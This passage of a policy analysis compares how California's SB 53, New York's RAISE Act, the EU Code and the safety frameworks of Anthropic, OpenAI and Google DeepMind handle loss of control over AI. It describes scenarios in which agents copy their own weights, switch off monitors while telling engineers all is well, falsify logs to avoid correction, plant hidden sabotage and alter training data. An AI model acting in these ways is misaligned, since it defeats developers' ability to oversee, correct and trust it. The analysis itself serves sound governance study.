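| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No harm needed, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

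A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, a far lower threshold than 50 people. Property damage alone is not enough. A developer would not have to report an agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data if the agent hurt nobody and deceived nobody at the company. Under the EU Code, the same event would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach or as serious harm to property.

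The deception clause is the only one that can cover a near miss. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which is necessary because researchers run such tests all the time. Deception of overseers that nobody tried to provoke is also better evidence of a model's propensities than deception in a staged scenario. The exclusion does not apply to tests designed for something else, such as measuring coding skill.

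In the runaway experiment described earlier, the agent copied out its own weights, but because nobody was hurt, neither the copying nor the loss of control was reportable in itself. The agent also switched off its monitor and told the engineers that everything was fine. The deception clause may well apply if those engineers work for the model's developer, but not if they work for a customer, because the model has to use deception "against the frontier developer". The clause also wouldn't cover an agent that disabled its monitor openly. A developer won't report deception it fails to detect, and when it does detect some, it is the first to decide whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased" risk.

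The report can be very short. It needs the date, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

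### Ten matters to describe

The framework is the centre of the act. Under section 22757.12, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" the following:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into its framework
2. setting and assessing thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
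4. reviewing assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the company in a way that ensures all this happens
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

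SB 53 only requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each listed topic, which is a weak requirement. A company that writes "we do not currently use outside evaluators" has met it for outside evaluation. The framework's thresholds also need only concern capabilities, as in the EU Code.

The act also contains no acceptance criterion and no rule requiring a company to stop. Under the EU Code, a company that expected an escape every ten days, as in the earlier example, would have to justify going ahead or hold the model back. Under SB 53, it must review the estimate as its framework describes, but it may release the model unless that framework forbids this. It must publish a summary of the result when it releases the model.

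SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to halt deployment at some threshold, it now has a legal duty to do so, although no legislator wrote that duty. The act therefore places stricter duties on companies that promise more, which leaves careful companies with most of the legal risk.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification. The act doesn't make clear which version binds the company until the change is published. If a company relaxed a threshold on 1 March, released a model on 2 March and published the change on 31 March, its lawyers would presumably argue that the new version applied on release day. The attorney general could answer that a company cannot comply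 with a published framework by following an unpublished one.

A large developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can be part of a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

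### Models inside the company

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which means making it available to third parties. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, the public gets no report on it. This is a serious gap because loss of control can happen before any release.

The tenth item on SB 53's list covers part of the gap. It requires the developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use and development, while lawyers dispute whether the EU Act covers incidents during testing at all.

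The duty is still light. The office receives summaries rather than test records, and only of assessments the company has carried out. The default schedule is every three months, but the company may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. A company that reported once a year might be describing models it had already replaced. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff who specifically need to see them, which protects secrets but prevents outside researchers from pointing out bad arguments.

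### False statements, redactions and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still violate the law.

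SB 53's rule against false statements works well for claims about what a company did or saw. If a company says it found no attempts to disable monitoring, but its logs contain 40, the attorney general has a strong case. The rule works much less well for overall judgments such as "we believe the risk of loss of control is low". Such a statement would be hard to prove false because there is no accepted method for measuring that risk, and a company that had run the usual tests could plausibly call its belief reasonable. The rule may encourage developers to state beliefs where they might otherwise have given numbers.

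Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not require developers to send officials the full text, but the five-year rule means a copy should exist if investigators ask for it.

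Staff may be the better source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update anyone who raises a concern monthly, and normally inform their officers and directors every quarter.

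The second ground is unusual in SB 53 because it lets an employee report that a company is dangerous even if the company has fully followed its framework. Whistleblowers can therefore question whether a framework is adequate, which the act does not otherwise address. But if the attorney general agreed with the employee and found no breach, he would have to seek a remedy under another law.

The whistleblower protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer who finds an alarming log while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. For covered staff, the definition of an incident involving model weights is wider than the one for company reports and includes cases that damage only property.

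### A million dollars per violation

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a statement the act forbids, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and tell the truth, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

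These fines are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while SB 53's $1 million is 0.005% of that turnover. The total penalty depends largely on how courts count violations, for instance whether skipping a test for three models is one violation or three. The publicity and legal discovery would probably hurt most of these companies more than the fine.

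The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when a watchdog accused OpenAI over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance (Fortune, 2026). A later complaint directly concerns loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

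If the watchdog has its facts right, this is about as easy a case as the act can produce. An official has to find the promise and confirm that the tier is missing from the published summary, without judging whether GPT-6 Astra is dangerous. For the same reason, OpenAI could answer the complaint by publishing the missing tiers, which alone would not make any of the models easier to control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

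On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair-competition claim, because that law covers business practices that break other statutes. The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose enforcement section provides only for a penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that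 every major laboratory has identified.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whatever the court decides about OpenAI, a company could have dozens of such episodes without having to file an incident report with California, as long as nobody was hurt and none met the conditions of the deception clause.

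Bonta's office had to subpoena OpenAI for information, and it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In its complaint, the office accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. California also has money at stake in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, but the state's financial interest may make his office less willing to sue again.

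California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opts in. This option covers only incident reports, so the duty to publish and follow a framework remains unless federal law overrides it. The act also bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on the subject.

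### Trust, and how much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and more than a dozen contributors, gives the most developed defence of this design. The report argues that if legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because the companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

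Among the report's contributors, Cuéllar co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI. These contributors bring practical knowledge to the report, but some of them also have an interest in the approach succeeding.

Others defend the act on similar grounds. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act for leaving room to experiment while giving the state data on risks as they emerge. The claim about data is doubtful for loss of control, because the most important data would concern small failures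 that injure no one, and most of those fall below the reporting threshold.

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. It objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It adds that a company could comply by publishing a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing". Even if a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the act does not require it to reduce the risk. ARI also wants an agency that can update the rules and respond to emergencies, and it quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

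Both sides draw on the governor's working group. Ziosi and her co-authors credit it with the idea of "trust but verify", while ARI quotes its warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The group was thinking of the tobacco industry, whose companies distorted what the public knew despite the evidence, and it concluded that independent verification was necessary. The text of SB 53 favours the critics on this point. It gives state officials reports and a right to sue, but no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model, and it does not require companies to let outside evaluators in. Bonta's subpoenas did not depend on any inspection power in SB 53.

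The law's defenders concede much of this. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The two sides therefore disagree less about what SB 53 contains than about how long it can be enough without further measures. Tran saw the law as a possible blueprint for national legislation, which is the use ARI most wants to prevent because Congress might take years to correct a weak standard. Legislators in Illinois and California have since turned to outside auditors and other assessors.

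SB 53 does not clearly impose a duty of care, and its text mentions due care only in the findings. Brookings, another think tank, nevertheless credits the act with creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The closest provision is in the penalty section, under which a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant" document. The attorney general could argue that two vague sentences about models circumventing oversight do not describe an approach at all. That argument would let a court reject the emptiest frameworks, but not a detailed one on the ground that the company had accepted too much risk.

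## New York's RAISE Act: a similar duty with a specialised state office

In June 2025, New York's legislature voted to forbid developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that rule, a court could have found that a developer had accepted too much risk, however detailed its framework was. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 19 December 2025, but she had already negotiated changes with legislators. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act drops the ban and closely follows California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it sets up a state office with a general power to make rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

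### What happened to the ban

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Developers had to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of such harm, and could not deploy the model if the risk remained unreasonable.

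In this version, "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to others. But it excluded use for training, developing or evaluating models, the internal use that matters most for loss of control. A company would have been barred from using an unsafe agent for ordinary business tasks such as payroll, but free to let it run experiments.

The amendment, in the text of the New York State Assembly (2026), repeals the whole article and puts a new one in its place. The main losses are these:

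| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployment | None allowed at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit based on risk |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Officials' access to the framework | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The published version, unless a new rule requires more |
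| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Court orders | The attorney general may seek an injunction | The act provides only for penalties |

The amended act's penalties are a tenth of the original's. It doesn't change existing remedies, so the attorney general can still seek a court order under other laws, as California's attorney general did against OpenAI. But she can no longer argue that a developer broke the RAISE Act by releasing a model that was too dangerous.

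In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her objection was fair, because the original text, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes, never quantified an "unreasonable" risk. This would have been a serious difficulty for loss of control, because a judge would have had no accepted test to apply.

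Still, courts don't need a numerical limit on risk to judge whether doctors and engineers acted reasonably. Under the June bill, the attorney general would probably have won only the clearest cases, such as one against a company that released a model after its own staff had concluded that the model was likely to escape and do great damage. The amended act doesn't prohibit even that release if the company's framework permits it and the company describes the risk honestly.

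### Fewer near misses to report

The amended act names loss of control more prominently than the June bill, which mentioned it only as something to test for. Under that bill, a developer's testing procedure had to examine whether the model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The amended act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, which lists a model evading control as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

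But the June bill would have given the state much more information about it by requiring developers to report the "escape of the model weights", the critical failure of a technical control, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Developers would have had to report such an event even if it hurt nobody, as long as it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The runaway experiment, in which an agent disables its monitor and copies itself to other servers, would very likely have qualified on all three grounds.

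The amended act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so the company might not have to report the same escape if nobody was hurt.

Narrowing the list probably matters more for loss of control than reducing the fines, because near misses are among the few sources of evidence about the risk. There was a case for narrowing it, since agents often do things that no user asked for, and cautious lawyers might have reported hundreds of trivial episodes. But the requirement of demonstrable evidence would have filtered out many of them.

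### What New York adds to California's rules

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that wrote two vague sentences about models circumventing oversight would have more trouble defending them in New York. Both states still let developers choose their own thresholds.

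When the governor announced the deal in December 2025, Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, claimed that the law "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways" (EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). His claim is fair as far as reporting and supervision go.

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose engineers find at noon on Tuesday that an agent has been falsifying its logs to avoid being corrected, and the evidence already supports a reasonable belief that this counts as an incident. The company must report it by noon on Friday, even if its investigation takes another three weeks to reach a formal conclusion, but it can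 correct the report later.

As in California, though, the company first has to notice the deception and judge it serious enough to report.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. None may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the supervising office's costs. The law therefore still sets a condition on deployment, but an administrative one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contact people and main owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

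New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January.

Like California, New York requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If a company finishes an assessment on 2 January, the state could therefore receive the summary as late as 30 April.

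New York's act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections. In September, however, Attorney General Letitia James invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

### The office and its helpers

The supervising office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. On 21 September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль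 за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that gives no final staff number.

DIGIT reviews incident reports and can fine companies that don't register. It cannot fine a company for breaking its framework, because only the attorney general can bring that case. On 17 November, Attorney General James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

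In November, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is supposed to provide outside expertise. Some 80 researchers will test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. One of the center's co-chairs, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, said it could work on the problem of agents escaping their test environments. The center will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*).

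This gives New York a source of technical judgment that SB 53 does not provide for, although Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. It could test a released model and perhaps show that a developer's published claims about it were wrong, but it could not examine a model that exists only inside the laboratory.

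### How far the office's rules could go

Section 1429 of the act authorises DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that support safety and transparency, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad and notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

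Rules about disclosure have the firmest basis in the act's text. For every test of sabotage or escape, DIGIT could probably require a company to report how many runs it made, which tools the model had, whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and what any outside evaluator found. It might also restore the June bill's requirement for enough detail to let others repeat the tests. The act's findings support such rules by calling for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

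A rule that told companies which tests to run would be harder to defend. The act requires a framework to cover the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them and the tests behind them. DIGIT could answer that a framework must describe how a company assesses catastrophic risk, and that a company using a worthless test isn't assessing that risk. A court might accept this argument for a minimum standard, such as giving a model the same tools in a test that it will have in use, but seems less likely to accept it for a complete testing procedure written by DIGIT.

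A rule that set the acceptable level of risk would probably fail. The legislature passed a ban on unreasonable risk and then repealed it, so any company challenging the rule would argue that the office cannot restore the ban by regulation.

The doubt about prescribing tests matters less for loss of control than it would for a better understood risk, because DIGIT has no reliable test of misalignment to prescribe. Detailed reporting would be more useful for now, since it would let DIGIT compare how different companies test for the same danger. The framework must also cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, which gives DIGIT a good basis for asking about propensities and monitoring as well as capabilities.

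No proposed rule had been found by 5 December 2026. National Law Review's compliance guide, written after 17 November, mentions guidance on registration and filing dates but no draft regulation. Spangler reported that Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Requiring developers to build one would probably take new legislation, because the act does not require them to be able to shut their models down. DIGIT can recommend changes to the act in its annual reports, but the first report is not due until 2028.

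Federal opposition may also discourage an ambitious rule. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

### An invented example under three laws

In an invented example, a company worries that its new model could sabotage the software it is asked to write. It builds a test of 200 coding tasks, in which testers tell the model to plant a flaw without a monitor noticing. The company's framework requires further safeguards before release if the model succeeds in more than 50% of the tasks on this test. The model succeeds in 60 tasks, or 30%. An outside evaluator then runs 200 tasks of its own, after letting the model practise against a copy of the monitor. The model succeeds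 in 110, or 55%.

Chance can hardly explain the 25-percentage-point gap between the two scores, since its standard error is about 5 points if the tasks are independent. The two methods must be measuring somewhat different things. The evaluator pushed the model harder, as a capability test should, so its result may be the better guide to what the model can do, but its tasks may also have been easier. The 55% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true rate under the evaluator's method could be just below 50%. Neither score measures how often the model would sabotage anything unprompted.

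Under the EU Code, the company normally has to use an outside evaluator. It must include the 55% result in its Model Report and justify going ahead despite it, with a safety margin for what its own test may have missed. The AI Office sees both scores, though possibly only after release, and the public may not see either.

The company may release the model if it finds the risk acceptable. It could argue that the threshold refers only to its own test, though that would be a weak justification unless it could explain what was wrong with the evaluator's test. If it accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, it must add the safeguards it promised and repeat the assessment. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release, but it can run its own evaluation afterwards and restrict the model.

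California's SB 53 does not require the company to use an outside evaluator. The company must follow its own framework, and the model is below the threshold on that framework's test, so the company may release it without further safeguards. If the framework makes the outside test part of the assessment, the company's published summary should include that test's result. If the company commissioned the test separately, it could probably publish the 30%, mention that an outside evaluator was involved and leave out the 55%.

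The developer could not safely write that "all testing" had placed the model below the threshold, because the ban on false and misleading statements would apply. If the published summary omits the 55% figure, state officials would have to learn of it from the evaluator or a whistleblower, or obtain it by subpoena.

**Under New York's amended act**, the company may also release the model, and the same rules govern what it publishes. The 72-hour deadline does not apply, because a high score on a test designed to elicit sabotage is not a critical safety incident. DIGIT might learn of the disagreement if the company already uses the model internally and includes both results in its quarterly summary. It could also ask whether a framework that does not cover conflicting results describes "in detail" how the company handles outside assessments. A new reporting rule could guarantee that DIGIT sees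 the 55% result, but DIGIT still could not block the release.

If the company's framework had included one sentence promising to count the highest score from any qualified evaluator, releasing the model without the extra safeguards would be a violation in both states. The penalty would be up to $1 million for a first offence.

Publishing only the 30% would have been riskier under the June 2025 bill, which prohibited knowing and materially misleading omissions as well as statements. The company would also have had to keep records that allowed others to repeat its test. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release, using the 55% as evidence. But she would have had to show that the model posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage, and a sabotage score on coding tasks could not have established that by itself.

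## How developers' frameworks define and measure loss of control

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks, one for regulators and an older one that began as the company's own policy. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under their laws, so whether a developer can be fined for breaking a promise may depend on which document the promise is in.

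Anthropic outlined its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and that it evaluates models' capabilities against a system of tiers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

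OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it similarly released a *Frontier Governance Framework*. The new document explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations and covers the four risks that the EU Code names, including loss of control.

### Anthropic: sabotage from inside the company

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds, and none is called loss of control. The closest is "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

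Anthropic expects this to apply first to models that AI companies use in their own work. For example, an agent with a hidden goal might write much of the code that trains its successor. It could alter the training data so that the next model has the same goal, then change the test results that would have revealed this. The company's managers would then be making decisions on false evidence, even though no model had escaped and nobody had been hurt.

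Anthropic's threshold depends on what a system can do and where it works, not on its propensities. A system qualifies if it could commit the sabotage when "directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". This is cautious, because no accepted test can show that a model is free of misalignment. But Anthropic gives no figures for "highly relied on", "extensive access" or "moderate capacity", and it concedes that it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two careful assessors could therefore both read the policy correctly and still disagree about the same model.

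When a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to cover it in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months. The report will describe the system's capabilities and propensities, how Anthropic monitors it, and how high the overall risk is. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest on what the systems are unable to do. Later, it will probably need more support, such as code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive people.

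Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but won't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The assurance may therefore lapse as models become harder to test, which is when outsiders will most want it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also reserves the term "catastrophe" for more extreme harm than SB 53 does. The policy's term covers existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents. An escaped agent that did $2 billion in damage before engineers shut it down would cause a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under the policy.

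### When Anthropic would hold back a model

Anthropic has stricter commitments for models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

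Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

The July revision settled a disputed case, in which AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual speed. The tools have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them, but Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace hasn't increased. This is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But a company could hand over much of its research to AI systems, creating opportunities for sabotage, and still be below the threshold.

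Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing outside those two situations too.

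Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the Risk Report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

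About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Seoul commitments contain the same distinction, between following a framework and having an adequate one.

### Two clauses that would satisfy the same duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, and then do what it described. Two clauses from Anthropic's policy show how much choice this leaves the developer. On misaligned systems, Anthropic writes, "We will detail the state of our AI systems' capabilities and propensities". For cases where it has a clear lead, it writes, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this".

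Both clauses are in the voluntary policy, but a company could put either one into the framework it publishes under SB 53, and either would describe an approach. California could then fine the company for leaving a known propensity out of a report if it chose the clause about detail, or for releasing a model too soon if it chose the clause about delay. The legislature imposed the same duty in both cases, but the company decides whether that duty means writing a report or holding back a product.

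### OpenAI: research categories and risk tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, for three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each level triggers particular commitments. Self-improvement has some bearing on loss of control, but the framework puts more directly related abilities in separate "research categories". These abilities include acting independently over long periods, replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging.

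When OpenAI introduced the research categories in April 2025, it said that they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking and that it was still developing threat models and tests for them. That version of the framework has no threshold for self-replication, so a model could become very good at copying itself without reaching one.

Misalignment does appear elsewhere in the framework. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment. However, according to the critique, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, and the framework generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

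Tying these safeguards to hacking makes some sense, since an agent usually needs hacking skills to break out of a sealed environment. But it needs far less hacking skill to sabotage work it has been given access to. A model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not trigger the safeguards.

The Frontier Governance Framework goes further on paper by treating loss of control as a full risk category with its own three tiers. OpenAI says the framework applies the relevant parts of the company's existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. It also aims to "document our current technical and organizational processes", and a description of current processes is easier to comply with than a promise about future ones.

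Whether OpenAI has a threshold for loss of control depends on which document it applies. This is the issue in the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI announced a further change on 18 August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework in response.

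Some of the new safeguards concern control directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. OpenAI now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead at about 20%.

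In the runaway experiment described earlier, the engineers took two weeks to notice that their agent had escaped. An alert within 30 minutes would be a great improvement, but the 30 minutes start when the system detects the activity, and that agent had switched off its monitor.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in 2025

Three other developers treated the risk quite differently in their 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so these versions may no longer be current.

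Google DeepMind's framework set capability thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". A model reached a threshold when it understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. At the lower threshold, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought. It said that safeguards for models able to evade such monitoring needed further research.

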